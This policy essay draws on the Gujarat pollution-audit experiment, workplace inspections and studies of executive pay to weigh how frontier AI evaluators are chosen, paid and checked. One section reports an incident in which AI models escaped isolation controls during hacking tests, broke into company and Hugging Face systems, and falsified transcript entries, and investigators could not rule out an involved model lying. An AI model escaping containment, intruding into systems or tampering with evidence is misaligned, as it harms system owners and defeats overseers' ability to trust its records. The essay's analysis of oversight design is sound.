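In 1996, the Gujarat High Court introduced a scheme that required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

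The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed a false report and close a plant that failed to file a report. California's AB 1405 relies on similar safeguards and likewise leaves the choice of auditor and the fee to the company.

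Audit prices suggested that auditors skipped much of the measuring. Control plants that reported what they paid for an audit gave an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who had agreed on the result beforehand didn't need to take samples, and so could undercut an honest competitor. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

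To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon afterward. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants under the old system were within the limit, including 73 percent that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

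The colleges' readings showed that auditors had falsely put 29 percent of readings below the limit, across all pollutants. The bunching alone would not have proved false reporting, since a plant that wants to save money will clean up just enough to pass.

### Four changes at once

The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants for a reformed system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.

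In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Auditors at the reformed plants still misreported some readings. They put 39 percent of particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

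By the second year, 15 audit firms were working under both the reformed and the ordinary system. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. The reform therefore changed what existing auditors had an incentive to report, and did not work only by attracting honest ones.

Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because every reformed plant got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent numbers. Rechecks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. And a randomly assigned auditor can't take proper samples if the fee doesn't cover the cost. A legislature that adopted only random assignment would therefore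 have no grounds for expecting an 80 percent improvement.

When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average), after falling for most of the previous year. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers introduced it at all the reformed plants at the same time, so another change at those plants at the start of the second year could also explain the rise.

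### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

The reformed plants had lower pollution as well as more honest reports. When survey teams measured emissions in both groups about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. One standard deviation of a common measure of organic waste in water was 203 milligrams per liter, so a fall of that size in this measure would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

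The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and a few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of the estimated fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 0.5 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.14, and capping the highest 1 percent shrank it to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, from 57 percent, which could easily be chance.

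Pollution fell even though compliance hardly rose, because the worst polluters cut their emissions substantially but mostly stayed above the limit. The other plants changed little. This fits the way the board punished violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity made up under 10 percent of its responses to plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but over 70 percent of its responses to plants at more than ten times the limit. In terms of Becker's rule, honest auditing raised the probability of detection for every plant, but the penalty was large only for plants far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little to fear from a truthful report.

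The threat of losing utilities was real, since about a tenth of the plants had lost theirs at least once in the year before the experiment. Yet around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the reform didn't change that. Some had closed or claimed an exemption, while others accepted the risk of a penalty. The researchers suspect that under the old system, the especially heavy polluters preferred to file nothing. An AI developer could do the same by declining a voluntary audit.

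Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge it, because the colleges that did the rechecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### More inspections under the same penalties

Alongside the audit reform, the same researchers tested whether more frequent visits from Gujarat's own inspectors would be enough to make plants pollute less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Penalties stayed the same, and compliance rose only slightly.

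An inspection often leads to no serious penalty, so the result is less disappointing than Becker's rule makes it look. The rule treats a doubled chance of punishment, not of inspection, as equal to a doubled fine. Suppose every visit to a violator leads to one response from the board, in the proportions the audit study found. A plant at 1.2 times the limit then faces less than a 10 percent chance of a closure warning or worse from one yearly visit, and less than 20 percent from two. For a plant at more than ten times the limit, the chance from one visit is above 70 percent. Extra visits assigned at random go mostly to plants where they can achieve little.

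The board concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. To compare this targeting with random inspection, Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of how inspectors and plants behave and fitted it to the experiment. In their simulations, the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The threefold figure depends on the model being right, whereas the experiment measured the weak effect of the extra visits directly.

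They also found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Discretion and honest data therefore complement each other, because inspectors who can choose which plants to visit need to know which ones pollute heavily, and false audits had hidden that information.

There are so few frontier AI developers that choosing which to inspect is easy, but choosing what to examine inside each one is harder. Doubling the routine tests required on every model could repeat the Gujarat result if the tests rarely covered the most dangerous abilities, or if a bad result had no consequence. Letting inspectors follow up on warning signs would probably achieve more with the same staff.

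Companies may also respond to the prospect of an inspection. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *Innovations in environmental compliance* reviews experiments with letters to taxpayers. In Denmark, a letter announcing a 50 percent chance of an audit raised reported income by 1.1 percentage points, and a letter announcing a certain audit raised it by 2 percentage points. Small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay paid 6.4 percent more tax after receiving letters about audit frequency and penalties. Such letters can fail if they do not change recipients' beliefs about the risk. A frontier developer with a large legal department presumably already knows how often a regulator inspects and would learn little from a letter.

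### Random workplace inspections in California

Better results came from California, where the state's workplace safety agency picks some employers for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to reviewers at the U.S. Department of Labor, the study compared changes over time in the two groups, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between them.

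Levine (2012) told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness. With only 818 workplaces, they could have missed a small loss, but they would probably have detected a large one.

Recorded injuries might have fallen because employers reported fewer of them. The drop in costs makes it less likely that employers merely stopped reporting cuts and bruises, since that would have saved little money. A more serious limit is that the sample consisted of single-plant firms, as Harvard's summary of the study (2012) notes. A small manufacturer may react to an inspector quite differently from a trillion-dollar company.

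One inspection achieved a lot in California, while twice as many achieved little in Gujarat. This may be partly because the Californian study compared an inspection with none, while the Gujarat plants already had some. Another reason may be that an injured worker costs the employer money through compensation and lost labor, whereas a textile plant that pollutes a river passes most of the damage on to people downstream. An inspector who points out a dangerous machine may therefore be saving the employer money, as Levine argued to Congress.

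Both situations occur with AI, but testing mandates for frontier models mostly address harm to outsiders, and the Gujarat experiments are the better guide to that situation.

### Who chooses and pays an AI evaluator

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, does not sell its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test models before release and give it computing credits. Evaluators without a relationship with the developers often cannot get full access. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't need developers' money, but it also relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

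An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives the clearest view of the terms. That July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with an unusually frank account of the conditions they worked under.

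OpenAI chose the investigators and set the period they could examine. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. The private version had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators stated that the public version omitted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

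OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators and selected about 285 transcripts of the models' actions. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. In total, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts over six days on site. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal research model behind roughly 95 percent of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to research.

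| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees | No fee; about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI |
| Who rechecked the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, 20 percent of readings, without notice | OpenAI commented on drafts; an outsider would need its records to repeat the analysis |
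| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |
| Access | Three scheduled visits a year | Three scheduled visits a year | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model |

Wijk and colleagues also disclosed in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

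An evaluator that refuses payment still depends partly on the company if the company can decide not to invite it again. METR could lose its next invitation by reporting honestly, much as a Gujarat auditor could lose the next fee. METR's conflict of interest is milder, and nothing suggests that it invented results as the Gujarat auditors did. As a nonprofit whose influence depends on its credibility, it also has strong reasons to be accurate.

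The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since described what a thorough investigation would need, including running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. A developer can currently refuse any of these requests, while a Gujarat plant that refused an audit risked closure.

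### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside frontier developers. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to doing so and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen instead of relying on records the company selects afterwards.

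That would improve access, which the Gujarat reform did not change. But if the developer picks the evaluator and can end the arrangement, the rest of the relationship would stay the same. The evaluator might even become more dependent on the developer, because it has more to lose from a permanent post than from a six-day visit. Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at a Cambridge research center, argues in Hindustan Times that embedded evaluation should not remain a private arrangement between large companies and nonprofits such as METR. She wants independent audits with continuous access that the company cannot withdraw, and government funding if necessary.

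Max Bazerman and other researchers have also argued, on psychological grounds, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff every day is certainly involved. In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported much more honestly when their incentives changed, which gives some reason to doubt that the problem is insurmountable. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at a plant.

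A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would have a public body assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator surely would. The industry should be able to afford this. Ten investigations a year at each of six developers, with $400,000 of computing per investigation, would cost $24 million before salaries, or about 0.14 percent of what Anthropic alone took in during the third quarter of 2026.

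Finding qualified evaluators for frontier models would be harder. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment, so the researchers could assign them at random and a plant could not predict which one it would get. Hatheway points out that most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. If only three or four outside groups are competent, random assignment still stops a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but the regulator will find it harder to dismiss a poor evaluator.

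### What a second evaluator can measure again

The Gujarat rechecks worked because a second visitor could repeat the auditor's reading at the same outlet. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the recheck reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the usual spread of readings. They averaged the results into an accuracy score that determined the auditor's pay. This is fair only if both parties measure the same thing and know how much two honest readings can differ by chance.

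Some AI tests meet these conditions better than pollution tests do. Wastewater changes from week to week, but a stored model is a file that a second team can run again on the same questions. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model assisted with 2 percent of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a recheck of 1,000 similar requests finds 6 percent. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.9 percentage points between two honest tests, so a gap of 4 points means something besides luck differed. The regulator could then find out whether the settings were different or the first report was false. The recheck requires the developer to keep the exact version that was tested and hand it over.

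Paying evaluators for accuracy suits fixed tests but not open-ended searches for danger. One team may spend two days trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon and fail, while a more skilled team may succeed in a week. The difference is weak evidence about the first team's honesty. Paying for agreement would do harm here, because a team that found a danger everyone else had missed would look inaccurate. A flat fee and plenty of time would probably work better for evaluators who search for new dangers. Holmström and Milgrom described the same problem in paying workers who have several tasks.

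For some risks, nobody has agreed on what to measure. Two competent teams can look at the same evidence and make different predictions about whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation that no one has tried yet. A regulator can recheck whether an evaluator ran the tests it described and reported them fully, but it cannot yet recheck the conclusion that the model is safe the way a college in Gujarat could recheck a chimney's emissions.

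In the OpenAI investigation, unlike in pollution inspections, models could interfere with the evidence. Models had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case that Wijk and colleagues found was small in scale. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, and although they didn't notice it lying to them, they could not rule that out.

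They did find a way to check whether OpenAI's records were complete. They randomly sampled 100 of the messages the models had exchanged and looked for the transcript each came from. From this they estimated that the models in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A regulator could require this kind of check even without agreement on how to measure danger, because it tests only whether the company handed over what it had.

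Honest audit reports also have little effect unless someone can act on them. The Gujarat plants that cut their pollution were mostly those that faced closure or loss of electricity. The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Commission's authority to restrict or withdraw a model, and American state law has nothing as strong. If developers respond as the plants did, honest audits will change how they handle results bad enough to be likely to cause a withdrawal, a lawsuit or a loss of customers. Auditors would report moderately bad results, but developers would launch the model anyway.

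A direct experiment on frontier developers would provide little evidence because there are too few of them. With six companies, there are 20 ways to choose three for a new audit system. Even if those three all did better than the other three, luck alone would produce that result 1 time in 20, and any less perfect result would be weaker evidence. But AB 1405 also covers auditors of ordinary AI systems, which should be far more numerous. Once California opens its registry in 2027, the state could recheck a random sample of those auditors' reports and learn how many are false, as the researchers in Gujarat did before making any reforms.

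## Studies of executive pay, earnings pressure and rule-breaking

Even after an honest audit finds problems, a company's managers decide how much to spend on fixing them. In *Short-Changing Compliance*, the legal scholars Armour, Gordon and Min (2018) argue that managers who hold shares tend to spend too little on compliance programs, the staff, training, checks and pay rules that keep a company's employees within the law. They later published the argument in the Yale Journal on Regulation as *Taking Compliance Seriously*. A compliance program costs money immediately but saves money only later, if the authorities investigate.

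### Why pay in shares might weaken compliance

If a company faces a 5 percent chance of an investigation each year, the chance of at least one is about 26 percent over six years and 64 percent over 20. A chief executive who leaves and sells every share after six years, roughly the average time in the job, avoids most of the 20-year risk. Money spent on compliance mainly protects later shareholders, while money spent on a new product may raise the share price before the executive sells.

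Armour and colleagues see a further problem with stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. On the day it expires, an option to buy at $100 is worthless whether the share price is $80 or $40. A compliance program that keeps the price at $80 instead of $40 therefore saves shareholders $40 a share but doesn't benefit the option holder. Restricted shares, which the holder cannot sell before a set date, keep losing value as the share price falls, so they avoid this problem, though not the problem of the early sale.

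Neither would matter much if investors could judge compliance programs. The share price would fall as soon as managers neglected compliance, and a manager who sold early would take the loss too. The argument therefore assumes that investors can't judge them. Companies do publish very little about these programs, and Armour and colleagues use a numerical example to explain why managers prefer not to disclose more.

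In the example, 90 percent of companies have a low risk of a penalty and 10 percent have a high risk, perhaps because they pay their salespeople aggressive bonuses. Managers know which type their company is, but investors don't. The penalty averages $10 million, and prosecutors halve it for a company with an effective program. An effective program costs a low-risk company $200,000 and a high-risk company $600,000, because the high-risk company has more to change.

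| | Low-risk company, effective program | High-risk company, effective program | High-risk company, cheap program that does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the program | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of a penalty | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected penalty | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Total expected cost | $700,000 | $3.1 million | $5.2 million |

The high-risk company does best in the long run with the effective program. But spending $600,000 on it would show investors that the company is high-risk, and they would deduct $3.1 million from its value. If it spends $200,000 like everyone else, investors cannot tell it apart and deduct only the average for all companies, $1.15 million. A manager who is about to sell therefore prefers the $200,000 program, even though it doesn't work. This choice keeps the company's market value $1.95 million higher until the sale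 and costs later shareholders $2.1 million.

Shareholders rely on the board of directors to correct this. Until the mid-1990s most directors received a fixed fee, which gave them little reason to care about the current year's share price. By 2016 outside directors of large American companies earned about $250,000 a year, with around 60 percent of it in shares, or closer to 70 percent at technology companies. Armour and colleagues think paying directors in shares gives them the same bias as the managers they oversee.

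The financial incentive for directors is fairly weak. Armour and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist David Yermack that a director gained 11 cents when the company's value rose by $1,000. The corresponding figure for bank chief executives around the financial crisis was $24. But Armour and colleagues argue that directors also learn what counts as success from being paid in shares. They cite studies in which companies that gave directors options were worse at policing the backdating of executives' options, and companies whose audit committees were paid in shares made more accounting corrections. These findings are correlations, and they concern accounting rather than safety.

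### Do investors really overlook compliance?

Investors respond to harm they can see. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that company values fall when injury rates rise, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. This is consistent with Armour and colleagues' claim that investors cannot judge prevention before the harm appears, but it limits the claim to violations that stay hidden for a long time. If a factory cuts its safety budget in January and injuries rise by summer, the manager probably still holds the shares when the price falls. Volkswagen's falsified emissions tests, by contrast, went undiscovered for years.

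Armour and colleagues also find some support in their own research on board committees. Their explanation implies that a company will invest openly in compliance once a prosecution has exposed it as risky, because it no longer has that risk to hide. Only 3.4 percent of public companies had a board committee devoted to compliance in 2016. Such committees are most common among banks, drug makers and healthcare companies, which prosecutors have pursued hard, and among companies with an earlier federal case against them. But companies in heavily policed industries also gain more from compliance, so the same pattern would appear even if companies could hide nothing from investors.

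A direct test would compare the share prices of companies with strong and weak programs before anyone had discovered a violation. This would require data that companies withhold and that the evidence above does not include, so the claim remains plausible but unproven.

A simpler possible explanation for low compliance spending is that investors know about it and don't mind, because the expected penalty is smaller than the saving. In the numerical example, compliance is always profitable in the long run, so managers who skimp on it are cheating their own shareholders. That may not hold for a frontier developer that faces a $1 million fine for violating SB 53. If skipping a test is profitable for shareholders too, making managers hold their shares for longer will not change the decision.

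Frontier developers also differ from the companies in the example because investors can see part of their programs in the safety frameworks and model reports that SB 53 requires. The example suggests that a cautious developer would then copy the least demanding framework in the industry to avoid looking unusually risky. But investors may not treat a worrying test result as bad news. A model that is good at breaking into networks is also good at programming, so the developer's share price could rise when the result is announced.

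### Injuries at companies that barely meet forecasts

A company's share price can fall sharply when its earnings fall even slightly short of stock analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers put workers at risk to meet these forecasts. They combined injury records that the federal workplace safety agency collected between 2002 and 2011 with the parent companies' accounts. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly reports from the factories, warehouses and other sites of 868 companies, excluding financial and regulated ones.

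Caskey and Ozel suspected that companies were under pressure when their earnings matched the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. The median site at those companies reported 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it by more. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in the periods of greatest pressure.

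Companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel used unusual cuts in general overheads as a stand-in. Injuries rose more at suspect companies that made larger cuts. The suspect companies also had higher output per worker, and a 10 percent increase in that output was associated with about 1 percent more injuries than at other companies.

Earnings pressure wasn't randomly assigned, so the study shows only a correlation, though one with a credible mechanism. Busy years that raise both profits and accidents are an unlikely explanation, because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts didn't have more injuries. It is harder to rule out that some managers cut corners in general, both adjusting their accounts to reach a forecast and running unsafe plants.

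People designing a law can learn most from the conditions that weaken the link. According to UCLA Anderson Review, which Caskey's own university publishes, injury rates at the suspect companies were more than 6 percent lower at sites with a strong union presence. They were 4.8 percent lower in states with high premiums for workers' compensation insurance, where an injury quickly costs the employer money. Companies that depended on government contracts also had fewer injuries, since officials check bidders' safety records. For AI, an insurance premium that rose after a bad test could have a similar effect, as could government customers who demanded the full results before buying.

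Other researchers have used the same approach to study other violations. Aneesh Raghunandan found that companies which just met their forecasts were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally. Jacob Thomas and colleagues found 15 percent more toxic pollution at companies close to their forecasts. Cuili Qian and colleagues found that injury rates were 10 percent higher when short sellers, who profit from a falling share price, were targeting the company.

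Worker safety improved in the two years after private equity firms bought public companies and took them off the stock market. This fits Caskey and Ozel's account, because the companies no longer faced the pressure of quarterly forecasts. But Armour and colleagues' reasoning about early sales implies that private equity owners should neglect compliance too, since they also plan to sell, often within a few years. UCLA Anderson Review suggests they keep the safety record clean because the next buyer will inspect it. An early sale may therefore do little damage when the buyer can examine what the seller did.

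### Options and workplace violations

Caskey and Ozel measured pressure from the stock market. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, studied executive pay instead. They matched the shares and options of American chief executives with penalties above $5,000 for breaches of safety, wage and other employment rules. Their data cover 1,916 companies between 2000 and 2018, or 17,831 company-years.

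Chircop and colleagues separated two incentives that an executive's holdings create. Delta is the change in the executive's wealth when the share price rises by 1 percent. Vega is the change in wealth when the share price becomes more volatile. It comes mainly from options, which gain from large price rises and lose nothing more once the price has fallen far enough. Comparing each company with itself over time, they found that violations rose with vega but not with delta.

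A one-standard-deviation increase in log vega, which is a nearly fivefold increase in vega itself, was associated with 6.7 percent more violations and 5.5 percent higher penalties. These percentages are hard to interpret because they are relative to averages of logarithms. A second analysis that counts violations directly implies an increase of about 8 percent. In either case the effect is small. The average company had 0.4 violations a year, so it would commit one more every 30 to 40 years.

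To get closer to cause and effect, Chircop and colleagues used a change in accounting rules. Before mid-2005, American companies could grant options without deducting the cost from reported profits. After the rules required the deduction, many companies granted fewer options, for a reason unrelated to workplace safety. The researchers compared the third of companies with the highest option costs per share, which the change affected most, with the third that had the lowest. Between 2002–2004 and 2006–2008, violations and penalties fell in the first group relative to the second.

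This is the best evidence in this literature that pay causes violations, but it has weaknesses. The groups were very different, with 0.2 violations a year at the option-heavy companies and 0.9 at the others, though Chircop and colleagues report similar trends in both before the change. The estimated effect on violations is barely statistically significant. It is also surprisingly large, at more than half of the option-heavy group's average on the logarithmic scale, while the main analysis found a small effect. The 2008 recession falls in the later period and may have affected the two groups differently.

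Earlier research on the same accounting change gives mixed results. Rachel Hayes and colleagues found little sign that companies chose safer investments or borrowed less after cutting options, but another study found that oil and gas companies insured themselves more heavily against price swings. Results are also mixed on whether options are linked to broader ratings of irresponsible conduct, with one study finding a link before 2007 and none afterwards.

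Chircop and colleagues also report, without giving the figures, that companies with more violations were more profitable. Profitable companies may commit more violations because they do more business. But violations may also increase profits, in which case managers who commit them are serving their shareholders.

### Shares, salaries and fines of every kind

Bouwmeester and Matthaei concluded in *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, published in the Dutch accounting journal MAB, that vega is not the whole problem, so replacing options with restricted shares may not be enough. They used the same database of penalties as Chircop and colleagues but included every type of regulation, from pollution to antitrust, and kept only companies with at least one fine. That left 684 companies and 6,150 company-years.

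Bouwmeester and Matthaei's main result is that a 20 percent increase in the equity share of executives' pay, for instance from 40 to 48 percent of the total, is associated with 16.5 percent more fines. When they allowed for differences between years, the estimate fell by about four-fifths and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Equity pay had grown over most of the period, so anything else that raised fines over time could have produced the original link. They point out that allowing for differences between years may also remove part of a real effect, because pay itself followed a time trend.

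Two of Bouwmeester and Matthaei's other results remain after controlling for the year. Fines rose with the executive's delta and fell where fixed salary was high relative to the company's size. The value of the executive's options made no clear difference. By contrast, Chircop and colleagues found an effect of options but none of delta. The studies differ in their samples, violations and statistical methods, so neither result is conclusive. If Bouwmeester and Matthaei are right, a developer that pays staff in restricted shares has not removed the incentive to break rules.

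These studies of fines count only violations that the authorities detected, so a company that hides its violations well looks law-abiding in the data. If share pay also encourages concealment, the studies understate its effect on rule-breaking.

A decision to release an AI model also differs from the typical violation in these samples. Local managers commit most workplace violations, and the chief executive influences those managers through budgets and targets. At a frontier developer, senior people make release decisions themselves, so their own holdings could affect those decisions more. But a release attracts far more attention than a missing guardrail in a warehouse.

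### Lawyers who are supposed to say no

A company's general counsel, or chief lawyer, has a job more like that of an AI developer's safety staff, since both are supposed to warn colleagues against profitable mistakes. In *Executive Gatekeepers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2015) used data on over 3,000 companies from 1994 to 2012 to study what happens when the general counsel also holds shares. More than two-fifths of the companies in the main Standard & Poor's stock indexes had a lawyer among their top executives.

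A company that expects trouble may both hire a stronger lawyer and pay that lawyer differently, which would distort a simple comparison. So Morse and colleagues took companies that had just hired a general counsel and were similar in industry, date and prior risk of fraud, and compared those that had recruited from a law firm with those that had recruited from another corporation. The comparison assumes that someone fresh from a law firm still identifies mainly as a lawyer and at first responds less to share pay.

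Hiring a general counsel reduced the risk of securities fraud, as measured by shareholder lawsuits, but share-based pay offset much of the reduction. When a 1 percent move in the share price was worth $52,851 more to the general counsel, the likelihood of a lawsuit rose by 1.4 percentage points, or 22 percent. That offset about two-thirds of the reduction, and nearly 90 percent in a stricter version of the test. For undetected accounting manipulation, share-based pay offset 12 to 19 percent of the reduction.

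Spending on research and development rose by 5.7 percent with the same change in pay. Morse and colleagues conclude that the lawyers shifted their time from watching colleagues to clearing legal obstacles for new products, much as Holmström and Milgrom's theory of workers with several tasks would predict. This shift could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. But the lawsuits are an imperfect measure of fraud, because shareholders sue when a share price drops, and a company with more experimental projects probably has more drops.

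Paying general counsel in shares did not weaken compliance with regulations, the area where they are most exposed to personal liability and loss of reputation. Personal liability may protect a gatekeeper against the influence of shares, or regulatory compliance may be the part of the job that nobody can put off. The study didn't vary liability, so its results fit either explanation.

### Taking pay back

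Armour and colleagues propose a clawback aimed at directors. Under a 1996 decision in Delaware, where many American corporations are incorporated, directors are liable for a compliance failure only if their neglect amounts to bad faith. Armour and colleagues found 41 later Delaware cases on directors' compliance duties. Defendants asked the court to dismiss the claim at the outset in 39 of these cases and succeeded in 32.

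The clawback would start after a company had accepted a fine or other sanction. A panel of perhaps three experts would examine the compliance program, decide how far current and former directors were responsible, and order them to return part of their share pay. The panel would publish its findings, so other boards could learn what a good program looks like. Shareholders could introduce the scheme themselves by making it a condition of their vote for directors' share awards.

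No director would pay back more than he or she had received in shares. At $150,000 a year, a director could lose about $750,000 after five years, plus any rise in the shares' value. The limit is there because a company's total bill after a federal prosecution can exceed $100 million, and directors who were personally liable for that much would spend the company's money on almost any precaution that might protect them.

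A director who still holds shares already loses money when a scandal lowers the price, so a clawback adds the most deterrence for those who have sold. But it must last long enough to work. If the risk of investigation is 5 percent a year, the chance of discovery is 14 percent within a three-year clawback period and 64 percent within a 20-year one. Shareholders must also want the clawback, and they have no reason to if the violations are profitable.

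Experience with clawbacks of executive pay is discouraging. A 2002 law let the Securities and Exchange Commission recover executives' bonuses after accounting misconduct. In the following decade, companies corrected their accounts more than 8,000 times, and the commission recovered pay from only six executives who had not taken part in the misconduct. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover incentive pay that was based on incorrect accounts, regardless of who was at fault. Releasing a dangerous model doesn't make the accounts incorrect, so this rule would not apply.

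### Fines and personal liability for managers

A government could also fine managers directly, which would let it set a painful penalty without endangering the company, its employees or its customers. But shareholders who profit from a violation may compensate the manager. Stanford CDDRL's *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs* summarizes Anat Admati, Nathan Atkinson and Paul Pfleiderer's mathematical model of this response.

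The result depends on how the shareholders induce the manager to break the law. In an invented example, a company worth $50 billion would gain $100 million from a violation. Its manager owns 0.1 percent of the shares and so would gain $100,000, but faces an expected fine of $500,000 and obeys the law. To change the manager's mind with shares alone, the company would have to raise the holding to 0.5 percent. The extra shares would be worth $200 million, twice the gain from the violation. Promising to reimburse the fine would cost an expected $500,000.

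Admati and colleagues favor limits on companies' freedom to reimburse their managers or buy them insurance against fines. Without such limits, the company bears the cost of a manager's fine. Companies could also compensate managers less openly, by raising their pay. Britain has held senior bankers personally responsible for compliance in their areas since 2016, and Armour and colleagues note that banks still fill the posts but must pay more to do so.

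*no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) calls for personal liability at AI companies. Giorgos Tsetis is an investor in Anthropic and xAI and cofounded a company that sells hair growth supplements. He writes that his own legal exposure there made him look for dangers missing from the safety checklist and made him more willing to delay a product. That addresses a weakness of testing mandates, which reward attention to whatever the test covers. However, this is one executive's recollection, and he does not compare his company with others whose leaders had no such exposure.

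Tsetis would punish leaders who know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, or who ignore or underfund their safety teams. But a rule that depends on what leaders know can encourage them not to find out. Until the 1990s, Delaware directors had no duty to look for violations unless something made them suspicious, and Armour and colleagues observe that this gave them a reason not to set up a compliance program. Similarly, an AI executive who never orders a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons can truthfully say that nobody knew it would. A testing mandate removes this defense, because skipping the test is itself a violation and running it puts the result on record. Personal liability and testing mandates would probably work better together than either would alone.

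### Bonuses for security

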